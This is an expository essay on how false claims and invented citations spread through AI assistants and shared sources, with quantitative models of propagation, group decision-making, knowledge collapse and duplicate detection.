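The editor-in-chief retracted the paper in March 2026, 16 months after publication, because it had three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the authors disagreed with the decision.

The evidence covers only parts of the loop people sometimes describe, in which the hoax went from chatbot to journal and back to chatbot. Both the chatbots and the paper repeated the hoax. But neither the paper nor the retraction notice establishes that the paper's authors learned of the disease from a chatbot, and they could have found the preprint with an ordinary search. Osmanovic Thunström says the journal citation then made chatbots treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, but she doesn't report a comparison of answers before and after the paper appeared.

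Anyone who had read the preprint's methods would have stopped the claim at once. The case shows how little the software and people involved read the preprint, more than it shows how convincing false documents can be.

### When an assistant finds the copy

Better evidence for the last step comes from citations of "Education governance and datafication", a paper that doesn't exist. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), Ben Williamson, who works on that subject, describes finding the paper credited to him in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. An online search turned up another version of the citation, with the same title but a co-author, a different year and a different journal.

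In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) reports that Google Scholar listed 43 citations to the same reference. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered confidently that the paper existed and gave as evidence a web page from a journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. This was one person's test of one reference, on models now about a year old, but it is a clear example of an assistant treating a copy of a claim as confirmation of it.

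Google Scholar makes this mistake easier to make. When it can't match a reference to a document, it sometimes creates an entry from the reference alone. This is useful for real books that aren't online, but it can also give a fake paper an entry and a citation count. Tay says that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the databases behind many academic search assistants, don't appear to do this.

Academic assistants can prevent invented references almost entirely. Tay describes a design in which every retrieved passage has an identifier and the model may cite only by identifier. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier exists and fills in the author, title and year from the database. This guarantees that the cited paper is real, but not that it supports the sentence or that a person wrote it and checked its claims. The manager's article would also pass, because it is a real page that contains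 the 40% figure.

Wikipedia had a similar problem long before chatbots. Somebody adds an unsourced statement to an article, a journalist copies it without naming Wikipedia, and another editor then cites the journalist as the source. Tay calls this "citogenesis", a term from the webcomic XKCD. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so a reader can check whether the statement was there before the journalist published it. An assistant's answer usually stays in one person's account, so if the manager doesn't mention that she used an assistant, nobody else can make that comparison. Errors are also harder to correct, because a Wikipedia editor can remove a statement for all later readers, while an assistant writes a new answer each time and may find any remaining copy of the claim.

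People can also spread a nonexistent paper without AI. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes an article that the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited it. Tay found citations to the education paper in articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but he doesn't trust those dates because he considers the journals too poor.

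### Retrieval loops and model collapse

Model collapse is a different feedback process that happens when developers train new models on text that earlier models generated. Rare material gradually disappears from the models' output, and after enough rounds of training the output becomes repetitive or wrong. Model collapse changes the model itself and depends on the training data as a whole.

The retrieval loop can change an assistant's answer without any change to the model. One new page can be enough, as Germain's hot dog contest showed within 24 hours. If the page disappears from the search results, the model may go back to its earlier answer. Filtering generated text out of the training data would protect against model collapse, but it would not stop an assistant from finding the manager's article.

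A model could also learn a particular falsehood in training. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers train them on the same open papers. Tay doubts this for individual references, which he thinks appear far too rarely in the training data to have a reliable effect, though he knows of no study that has tested it. The bixonimania case doesn't settle the question, because Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots were both trained on crawled web pages and connected to the live web, and either could explain their answers.

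### When a claim keeps spreading

Whether a reused claim spreads or dies out depends, as with an infectious disease, on *R*, the average number of further published texts that repeat it uncorrected as a result of each text that contains it. If *R* is above one, each round of texts is, on average, larger than the last. If *R* is below one, the claim dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − *R*) texts, including the first.

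For claims that spread through assistants, *R* is the product of four quantities:

*R* = *n* × *a* × *p* × *u*

Here *n* is the number of AI answers that retrieve the text, *a* is the share of those answers that adopt the claim, *p* is the share of adopting answers that someone uses in a published text, and *u* is the share of those published texts that repeat the claim without correcting it.

Suppose 200 answers retrieve the manager's article, 55% adopt the 40% figure, 1% of those end up in a published text and 85% of these texts go uncorrected. Then *R* is 0.94, and the claim appears in about 15 texts on average before it dies out. With 250 answers, *R* is 1.17 and the claim keeps spreading. If editors caught half of the texts that now go uncorrected, *R* would fall to 0.58 and the average total to 2.4 texts. Because the quantities multiply, even a fairly weak check at any step can greatly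 reduce the spread when *R* is near one.

*R* can't stay above one indefinitely. People ask a limited number of questions about scheduling software, and once there are many copies, they compete for places in the same search results. Each copy then reaches fewer answers, so *n* falls. *R* is also an average, and individual texts vary widely around it. A page that assistants retrieve for every question on a topic could lead to dozens of copies, while most pages lead to none.

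Researchers have measured only some of these quantities, and none of them for ordinary claims. The 55% is close to the adoption rate Zhu and colleagues found, but they wrote their documents to fit each question. The 85% comes from Zhao and colleagues' preprint data, which cover references rather than claims and leave out rejected manuscripts. Massive Science reports another figure that bears on *u*. Of the papers citing a fraudulent study of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, 96% did not mention its retraction. This probably overstates how often errors go uncorrected, because most authors who knew about the retraction would not have cited the study.

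The other two numbers in the example are invented. The company that runs an assistant could work out *n* from its records of what the assistant retrieves. Estimating *p* would be much harder, because someone would have to match published texts to private answers.

The rising number of invented references doesn't show that *R* is above one, because models can keep producing new fakes and the total could rise even if nobody ever copied an old one. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works that already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers, which looks like copying. But in their main count they treat a reference as valid if several papers consistently cite the same title, so the count can miss the fakes that have spread furthest.

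Even when the same fake citation appears in several papers, authors may not have copied it from one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes an analysis of the Williamson reference, which concludes that such fakes are predictable combinations of real authors, journals and keywords. Two authors who never read each other's work could therefore get the same fake citation from the same model. Elsevier's sample reference may also have spread without copying between authors, if they left it in a template.

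The 43 citations to the education paper aren't enough to estimate *R* either. If every citing text except the first copied the reference from an earlier one, then each text was copied 42/43 times on average, or just below once. That average would be the same whether the reference was still spreading quickly or had stopped years ago. To estimate *R*, someone would have to find out which text copied which, and average only over texts old enough for others to have copied them.

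## Many people consulting the same assistants

A false claim can also become common without people copying it from each other, because many people may ask the same assistant the same question. Each of them might reasonably accept a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer. But a group often corrects its mistakes only because its members make different ones, so it loses that protection when everyone gets the same wrong answer.

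### A vote among 101 managers

Suppose 101 hospital managers vote on whether scheduling software reduces waiting times. Each manager's own opinion is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, as with the 101 researchers who could pool their experiments.

Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and vote the way it answers. Each manager is now right 15 percentage points more often. But all 101 votes are identical, so the majority is wrong one time in five, up from one in a thousand.

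Most of this loss occurs well before everyone uses the assistant:

| Managers who follow the assistant | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 94% |
| 30 | 83% |
| 51 or more | 80% |

If 30 managers follow the assistant and it is wrong, 51 of the other 71 would have to be right for the vote to be correct, and on average only 46 are.

The example assumes a question with two possible answers, equally competent managers, an assistant that tells everyone the same thing, and followers who drop their own opinions completely. If the managers wrote down their opinions before asking, the best rule would be to count the assistant's answer as about 2.2 extra votes, since ln(0.80/0.20) is about 2.2 times ln(0.65/0.35). The group would then do slightly better than without the assistant. So the harm comes from replacing 101 opinions with one, and a group can avoid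 it by counting the managers' opinions along with the assistant's.

This also matters only if the group pools its opinions. If each manager decides only for her own hospital, the assistant is an improvement, because on average 81 of the 101 decide correctly instead of 66. However, when managers err independently, around 35 hospitals choose wrongly on every question, and the others can serve as a comparison. When they all rely on the assistant, usually nobody is wrong, but on one question in five everybody is, and no hospital has made the other choice to compare against.

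### When everyone adopts the better tool

People who compete for the same things can be worse off using the same tool, even when no voting is involved. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

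Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a sudden shock. The usual worry about monoculture involves such a shock and comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if all the plants are alike. A small example uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they discuss. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 if the ranking is a firm's own, and by 0.46 if it is the algorithm's. The algorithm is therefore slightly more accurate, putting the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

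| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 123.6 each, although they would each have got 124.1 if neither had. When they share a ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the second candidate on the list, whereas if it made its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates itself and sometimes find a good one that the first firm missed.

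The general theorem requires two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off in total.

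The theorem doesn't imply that every shared algorithm is harmful. In the example, the loss is less than half a percent, and both firms would gain if the multiplier fell below about 0.45. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

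The hospital managers aren't in this position, since a correct answer is no less useful to one manager because others have it too. Laboratories choosing what to study are closer to it, because the second laboratory to pursue an idea usually gains less. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. According to OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a summary of the study, 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. If many laboratories get the same few suggestions, they may all overlook the same alternatives.

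### What agreement among agents can show

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that agreement among assistants alone can't justify trusting their answer, however many assistants a user asks and however much data the user has about their answers. They consider agents that screen items, such as papers, for a human expert who sees only what the agents pass. They assume that all the agents respond to the same features of an item, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same errors.

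Suppose the agents are looking for sound papers but judge them only by how polished they are. Half the papers are polished, and 80% of those are sound, compared with 10% of the rough ones. Agents that pass every polished paper and reject every rough one agree completely but are wrong about 15% of the papers. Adding more agents of the same kind or combining their answers more cleverly can't lower that error rate. If only 20% of the polished papers were sound, the agents would give the same answers but be wrong about 45% of the papers, so a reader couldn't tell from the answers alone which error rate applied.

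Chang and Zhang's result goes further than Bara's proof about two matching reports because it allows an unlimited number of them. Agreement can still be good evidence if the agents' errors are independent, but the user has to learn from another source that they are.

Having experts judge the papers that the agents pass provides more information, especially if someone records which agents found each paper. In Chang and Zhang's invented example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions, and experts accept 120 of them. Each reviewer found 30 of the 120 that the other two missed, each pair found another 6 that the third missed, and all three found the remaining 12. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer missed, the first found 36, and the second found only 6 of those, or one in six. If the second reviewer was no better at finding papers that the first had missed, then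 the 30 it found alone were at most a sixth of the acceptable papers that both the first and third missed. There must then have been at least 180 such papers, and all three reviewers missed at least 150 of them. Together they found at most about 44% of the acceptable papers.

The expert acceptance rate of 60% does not measure this. To estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed without making assumptions about the reviewers, someone has to read papers that none of them nominated. In the example, a random sample of 192 of the 800 rejected papers gives the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 acceptable papers. Similarly, a manager who has asked three assistants may learn more from checking a few documents that none of them cited than from asking a fourth assistant.

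### Agreement that comes too early

Shared information can also harm a group by ending its research too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests this work.

In the simpler version, a group of doctors can prescribe an old drug that works 50% of the time or a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old drug's success rate but think the new one's could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she believes is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, nobody collects more data on it, and the group stays wrong permanently.

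Zollman simulated groups of three to ten doctors. When everyone saw everyone's results, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse drug than when each doctor saw only two colleagues' results. One unlucky batch of results could turn a fully connected group against the new drug all at once. In the less connected groups, some doctors didn't hear about the bad batch, kept prescribing the new drug and eventually convinced the others. An assistant that gives every doctor the same summary of all the results would make the group more like the fully connected one.

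Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations, varying the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of patients per doctor in each round from 1 to 6,000, and the number of doctors from 4 to 100. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times. Less communication helped only when the group was fairly small, each batch of data was small, and the two drugs were almost equally good. Otherwise it only slowed learning.

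The number of patients needed to tell two drugs apart depends heavily on the difference between their success rates. It takes about 250,000 patients to put rates of 50.1% and 49.9% two standard errors apart, but only about 25 for rates of 60% and 40%. When the difference is that large, a misleading batch is rare and the next batch soon corrects it.

The reply seems right about most questions, though some research involves small effects and few studies. More communication would also have helped in Greenberg's case, since many authors apparently hadn't heard of the six critical papers on β amyloid. Giving every author an assistant that found those papers would have done more good than keeping the authors apart.

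*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods that improve group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while. Sparse communication can do this, but so can people's reluctance to change their minds and noise in what they tell one another. Everyone can therefore read the same summary without harm, as long as some of them keep testing the less popular answer.

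### Knowledge collapse

Zollman's doctors keep generating new data while they disagree, but over a longer period, people who rely on AI might stop producing some kinds of knowledge or forget that they exist. Andrew Peterson calls this "knowledge collapse". *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. In his model, people can learn from the full range of sources or, with less effort, from an AI system whose output leans toward common views. Collapse isn't inevitable because people, unlike an AI model in training, can decide that the wider range is worth the extra effort.

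A minority view that assistants underreport can survive if enough people consult the original evidence. Suppose 10% of the documents on a subject express a minority view, and assistants mention it half as often as the documents do. If every new document came from an assistant's answer, the view's share would fall to 5% in the next round of documents and to 0.3% after five rounds. If half the new documents came from people who had consulted the original evidence and reported the view at its full 10%, its share would settle at about 6.7% instead of continuing to fall.

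Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how good AI advice could erode shared knowledge. People who work out answers for themselves also add to a stock of general knowledge that others can use. An AI agent that gives good personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort sharply enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains good. Making the AI more accurate can therefore leave people worse off beyond a certain point. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

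*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls this a serious account of a real risk but points out that the result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which was not measured. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption already looks wrong for mathematics, where AI has solved open problems (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). It may still be reasonable for knowledge that requires observation, such as how long patients waited at a particular clinic.

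Both models resemble an older puzzle, Rogers' paradox. In a changing world, copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so copying spreads. But copiers do well only while enough other people are still learning. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than learners, and by then the population as a whole is no better off than it was without copiers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can also learn from an AI system that tracks the population's average. The paradox persisted unless people could recognize that a copied answer had failed and then learn the answer for themselves.

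In the hospital case, a manager would have to measure her own waiting times after buying the software to check the 40% figure. If they didn't fall, she would know the figure did not apply to her hospital. Most users would never get that kind of feedback on a claim about history or a distant country.

### Whether AI is narrowing science

The largest study of AI's effect on the range of science covers mainly older tools. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to classify titles and abstracts, they identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI.

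The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another program to place each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They sampled papers and measured the distance from the center of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for others. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

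Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as less engagement among researchers. Citations were more concentrated among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers. But the papers citing a typical AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of work than those citing other papers, so the narrowing didn't come from AI papers inspiring a narrower range of work.

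This is weak evidence about research assistants. The most common methods in the AI papers included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognize images. A geologist might train one of these on satellite pictures, but wouldn't use it to find out what the literature says. Large language models were among the 15 most used methods, but Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the large language model era preliminary. The best explanation they found for the narrowing was data availability, since AI was most useful on subjects that already had plenty of data. Topics with little data could lose attention for that reason even if every scientist used a different model.

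The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it also doesn't mean that science as a whole has lost that share of its topics. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the abstracts. Papers that use neural networks tend to mention them, which could make a paper on skin cancer look closer to one on asteroids. Scientists who choose AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

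Scientists now use AI often enough that the same assistants could plausibly influence many of them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed used some form of AI every day. Hall reports that the survey covered 637 scientists, recruited through online panels that may have overrepresented frequent users. "Some form of AI" also includes specialized models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, so the share who consult an assistant daily may be lower.

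In a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, scientists reported a tilt toward safer questions, which fits the worry about narrowing, but also more insights from other fields. These are the scientists' impressions of their own work. Nobody has yet repeated Hao and colleagues' measurements to compare scientists who use research assistants with similar scientists who don't.

### How varied the models' claims are

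A more direct test is to collect many answers on one subject and count the different claims in them. Wright, Masud and colleagues did this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) for 27 language models and 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They asked each model about every topic in 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about...". One program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and another grouped claims with the same meaning.

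For each model and topic, Wright and colleagues calculated the exponential of the entropy, which is an effective number of equally common claims. They did the same for up to 40 pages from a Google search on the topic. The search pages averaged 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the average of 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. They consider this difference a lower limit because their sample of search results was less complete than their samples of model answers.

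Across all the models, the effective number was about 940 when they answered from memory and about 1,600 when they received passages from search results. Retrieval closed roughly 30% of the gap between memory and web search. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more. Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones from the same company, except in the Qwen family. Models' answers became more diverse over about three years, which is the opposite of what knowledge collapse would predict.

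Retrieval helped more with some countries' topics than others, and most where the search results were varied (a correlation of 0.73). For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues compared, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. No country showed the reverse. An English-speaking user who asks about an event in one of these countries is therefore more likely to get the account from English sources.

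The measure counts distinct claims whether or not they are true, so a model that invented a new date for the fall of the Berlin Wall in every answer would score well. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be considered together with accuracy and relevance. They did not trace the claims to their origins, and their retrieval system was much simpler than a deep research agent, which can search many times and follow up what it finds.

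### Reasons to expect less harm

People relied on the same sources long before AI assistants existed. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and news outlets often run near-copies of the same article. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that writers already produce similar articles when they all rely on Google's top results, although AI makes them much cheaper to produce. The same worry existed in science, and in 2008 James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, linked electronic publication to a narrowing of research.

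This weakens the example of the 101 managers, whose errors were completely independent at the start. Suppose they had instead taken their opinions from seven trade journals with about equal readerships. If each journal was right 65% of the time and the journals' errors were independent, the majority would have been right 80% of the time, the same as with the assistant. With only five journals it would have been right 76% of the time, and switching to the assistant would have helped. So the group loses only if its members previously had the equivalent of more than seven independent sources. Nobody seems to have measured that number for any real group of users.

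Assistants can also bring neglected work to people's attention. AI search cites many websites that ordinary search doesn't return, and the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported more insights from other fields. But models favor highly cited papers, so the evidence that assistants find overlooked studies is weaker than the evidence that they reach different websites.

Answers also vary between runs, users and companies, as the low overlap between repeated deep research reports showed. If this variation affects only which sources an assistant cites, it doesn't make the vote more accurate, because the managers still get the same conclusion. If it affects the conclusion, the vote's accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. If an assistant were right in 80% of runs on every question, the majority of the 101 managers would almost always be right.

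But real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the assistant is right in 95% of runs on three-quarters of questions and in 35% of runs on the rest, where a popular false claim misleads it. It is still right 80% of the time, and its answers to the hard questions vary a lot. The majority answer, however, is right on nearly all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones, or about 75% overall. The group does worse than a single manager with a single answer because the vote discards the correct minority answers to hard questions as well as the wrong minority answers to easy ones.

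Using assistants from different companies would help if their errors were independent. If the managers were divided evenly among three such assistants, each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time, or 94% with five assistants. But in the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, models from three companies preferred largely the same papers, which suggests that their errors may not be independent. Using assistants that draw on different material may help more than using assistants from different companies. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that combine what people know. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every environment, and replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

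The best argument for a shared tool is probably that many people can help correct it. If each of the 101 managers had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a mistake, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would. The developer could then fix the answer for everyone, whereas 35 managers with separate mistaken opinions would each need correcting. According to Hall, 89% of the surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output.

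Full Fact's before-and-after tests suggest that corrections can spread this way. But an assistant that quickly accepts a correction may accept a new falsehood just as quickly, as in Germain's hot dog test. In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, if a shared system updates faster than a certain speed, no way of weighting people's views in its training reliably improves what they learn across a broad range of conditions.

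## Tracing claims to their origins

Five copies of a press release would do little harm if the assistant or its reader treated them as one source. A developer can delete the copies before the model reads them, tell the model how to count them, or record where each claim came from. All three methods require finding out which documents are related, as does checking a claim by hand.

### Deleting copies

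Metales and colleagues ran a copy detector on 200,000 news articles. The detector compares wording by splitting the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. If two articles from different outlets share at least 60% of their combined runs, the detector links them, and linked articles form a chain.

All the false matches the researchers found came from standard text such as login pages, so they tried deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles before running the detector. Only three of the 27 false matches remained, but the detector also missed seven of the 123 real ones.

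To find out whether deleting copies helps, researchers simulated a stream of news reports with 500 true claims and 171 false ones. One to three independent sources reported each true claim. Each false claim appeared in one source's report and ten word-for-word copies of it. A language model decided which claims to accept, seeing either all the reports so far (up to ten) or only the earliest report from each chain.

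| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one report per chain | Change in true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | −4.2 points |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | −1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | −1.2 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it already believed most claims after a single report, and deleting copies can't help with that.

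Many false claims still got through because the judge sees two apparent sources if the detector misses even one copy. The detector catches a lightly edited copy 92% of the time, so the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With 30 copies, the chance would be 92%. Anyone spreading a false claim can therefore partly defeat the detector by publishing more copies.

Replacing the judge with a counting rule worked badly. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains let in 57% of the copied falsehoods and excluded the half of the true claims that had only one source.

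### Copies in different words

The detector missed every article that a language model had reworded, so Metales and colleagues compared names, dates, numbers and quotations instead. A reworded copy usually keeps these, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones, such as another witness. If fewer than 40% of these items in the later article are new, the test classifies it as a copy.

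The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% of those by Llama 3.2. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 also invented a few extra details for each rewrite, the test caught 74%.

The test did much worse on articles that journalists had based on the same source, catching only 11 of 63, or 17%. A journalist who rewrites a wire story or press release usually adds some names and figures. In the hospital example, the news site that added a general paragraph about waiting lists could easily pass as a second source for the 40% figure. The test also can't distinguish an article in which a minister confirms a claim from one in which the minister denies it, if both contain the same names.

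The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. Showing phi4 one report per chain reduced its acceptance of reworded falsehoods from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of reworded falsehoods fell from 62% to 9%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 points, because repetition had been making it more likely to accept those too.

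Neither detector helps when outlets agree on a false claim and then write separate articles about it, because there is no copy to delete. In these cases, phi4 accepted 61% of the false claims with the detectors and 62% without them.

### Telling a model to count each source once

Adding an instruction is easier than adding a detector, but phi4 and Llama 3.2 largely ignored a note saying that several reports were copies. Even a model that follows such an instruction perfectly can become less accurate.

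Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 cases. In each case, two sources gave three reports apiece on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. The count-once instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source.

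Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly every case. With it, they followed the rule in all 2,976 cases. This did no harm when reports from one source were perfect copies, but when the reports were independent despite sharing a source, the typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points.

The rule did this damage because it discarded four of the six reports. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and all six independent reports favor yes. The probability of yes is then 98%, but a model that counts only one report from each source will put it at 78%. If the earliest report from each source favors no and the other four favor yes, the correct probability of yes is 78%, but a model following the rule will put it at 22%.

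Reports that name the same source may not share the same errors. If a newspaper sends three reporters to measure waiting times separately at three hospitals, counting the newspaper as one source would discard the evidence from two of the hospitals.

The other two commercial models in the main test responded differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed, so the instruction reduced its typical error from 18 points to 3 when the reports were copies. But the instruction raised its error from 12 points to 21 when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna tended to stick to the starting probability and rarely followed the rule correctly, but its typical error with independent reports still fell slightly, from 28 points to 25. So checking that a model follows the instruction doesn't show whether the instruction helps.

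A milder note avoided most of the harm. It said that copies add nothing but different original reports from one source may add something, and it warned against both overcounting and undercounting. The note barely changed the strong models' answers and never made any of the four models noticeably less accurate. When the reports were copies, though, it helped Haiku much less than the count-once rule did.

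In ordinary use, assistants don't know how strongly their sources' errors are correlated. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description in 998 of the cases, Opus matched the correct probability in 319 and Sol in 435, partly because they no longer had the numbers needed to calculate it. A count-once instruction might therefore do less harm in ordinary use than in this test, or even help. A developer could find out by comparing a model's accuracy with and without the instruction on questions with known answers.

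### Linking papers to one trial

Medical researchers have long had to work out which papers share a source. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, and a meta-analysis pools their results. If a meta-analysis counts one trial twice, its result looks more certain than it is. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, calls double counting a more serious problem than missing studies, which had received more attention.

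There are many opportunities to make this mistake. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* (Chau, Ofori-Manteaw et al., 2026) describes an analysis of 191 trials, 46% of which led to further papers. These trials produced 475 more papers within five years, including 51 from a single trial. In one well-known case, hidden duplicates made a treatment's benefit look 23% larger in a meta-analysis.

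The effect may often be smaller. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found duplicates in six (6.9%) of the meta-analyses by Korean authors. The researchers could recalculate only two of the six. The duplicates had raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14 in one and had not changed it in the other.

*Chapter 5* of the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to systematic reviews, tells reviewers to count studies rather than reports (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024). Reviewers should link all the reports of a study but keep the later ones, which may contain useful details about how the researchers carried it out. This avoids the main fault of the count-once instruction, which is that it treats every report after the first as worthless.

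The simplest way to link papers from the same trial is by its registration number, but many papers omit it. *Searching for trials* cites a 2012 study by van de Wetering and colleagues that found registration numbers in 55% of one sample of trial reports and 60% of another. When the number is missing, reviewers compare authors, sponsors, hospitals, doses, dates and numbers of participants. Li and colleagues call this "detective work", because two papers from one trial may have no authors in common or may report contradictory results. Sometimes reviewers have to write to the researchers to find out.

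Publishing several papers from one trial isn't necessarily bad practice. Chau and colleagues give the example of RAPIDO, a rectal cancer trial with separate papers on effectiveness, safety, scan quality, patients' quality of life and five-year results. Each paper names the trial, so a reviewer can easily group them.

An assistant could also group papers by registration number, but giving a model the numbers isn't always enough. The grouping instruction that worked for GPT-5.5 failed for Gemma 3 4B. Krishna and colleagues found that Gemma still treated the second paper as independent in every attempt on both claims. It would probably be safer to have ordinary software group the papers and give the model one entry per trial, listing all of that trial's results.

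### Shared mistakes

Copying between web pages can leave traces, even though the pages have no registration numbers. *Integrating conflicting data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) is about combining databases that contradict one another. Shao and colleagues cite it as an example of inferring from the data which sources depend on each other and weighting their votes accordingly.

Shared mistakes are especially useful for tracing a claim to its origin. Suppose two directories each list the phone numbers of the same 1,000 clinics, and each is right about 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right for about 810 clinics, so matching correct numbers are little evidence of copying. But a phone number can be wrong in so many ways that independent errors would rarely match. If the directories share 20 identical wrong numbers, one almost certainly copied the other,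 or both copied a third.

Looking for shared mistakes works best when two sources cover many of the same facts. Two news articles about one clinic offer much less to compare, though a shared misspelling of the clinic's name would be a strong clue. Accurate copies have no mistakes in common, so finding none doesn't establish that two sources are independent. Metales and colleagues list other clues that journalists use, including agency credits, common ownership, shared quotations and publication within hours of an earlier article.

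### Grading every step

Nobody would need to reconstruct a claim's history if each program that handled the claim had recorded doing so. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes a system based on how medieval Islamic scholars studied hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did that people had passed down over generations. The scholars attached to each report a list of everyone who had transmitted it and assessed how reliable each person was.

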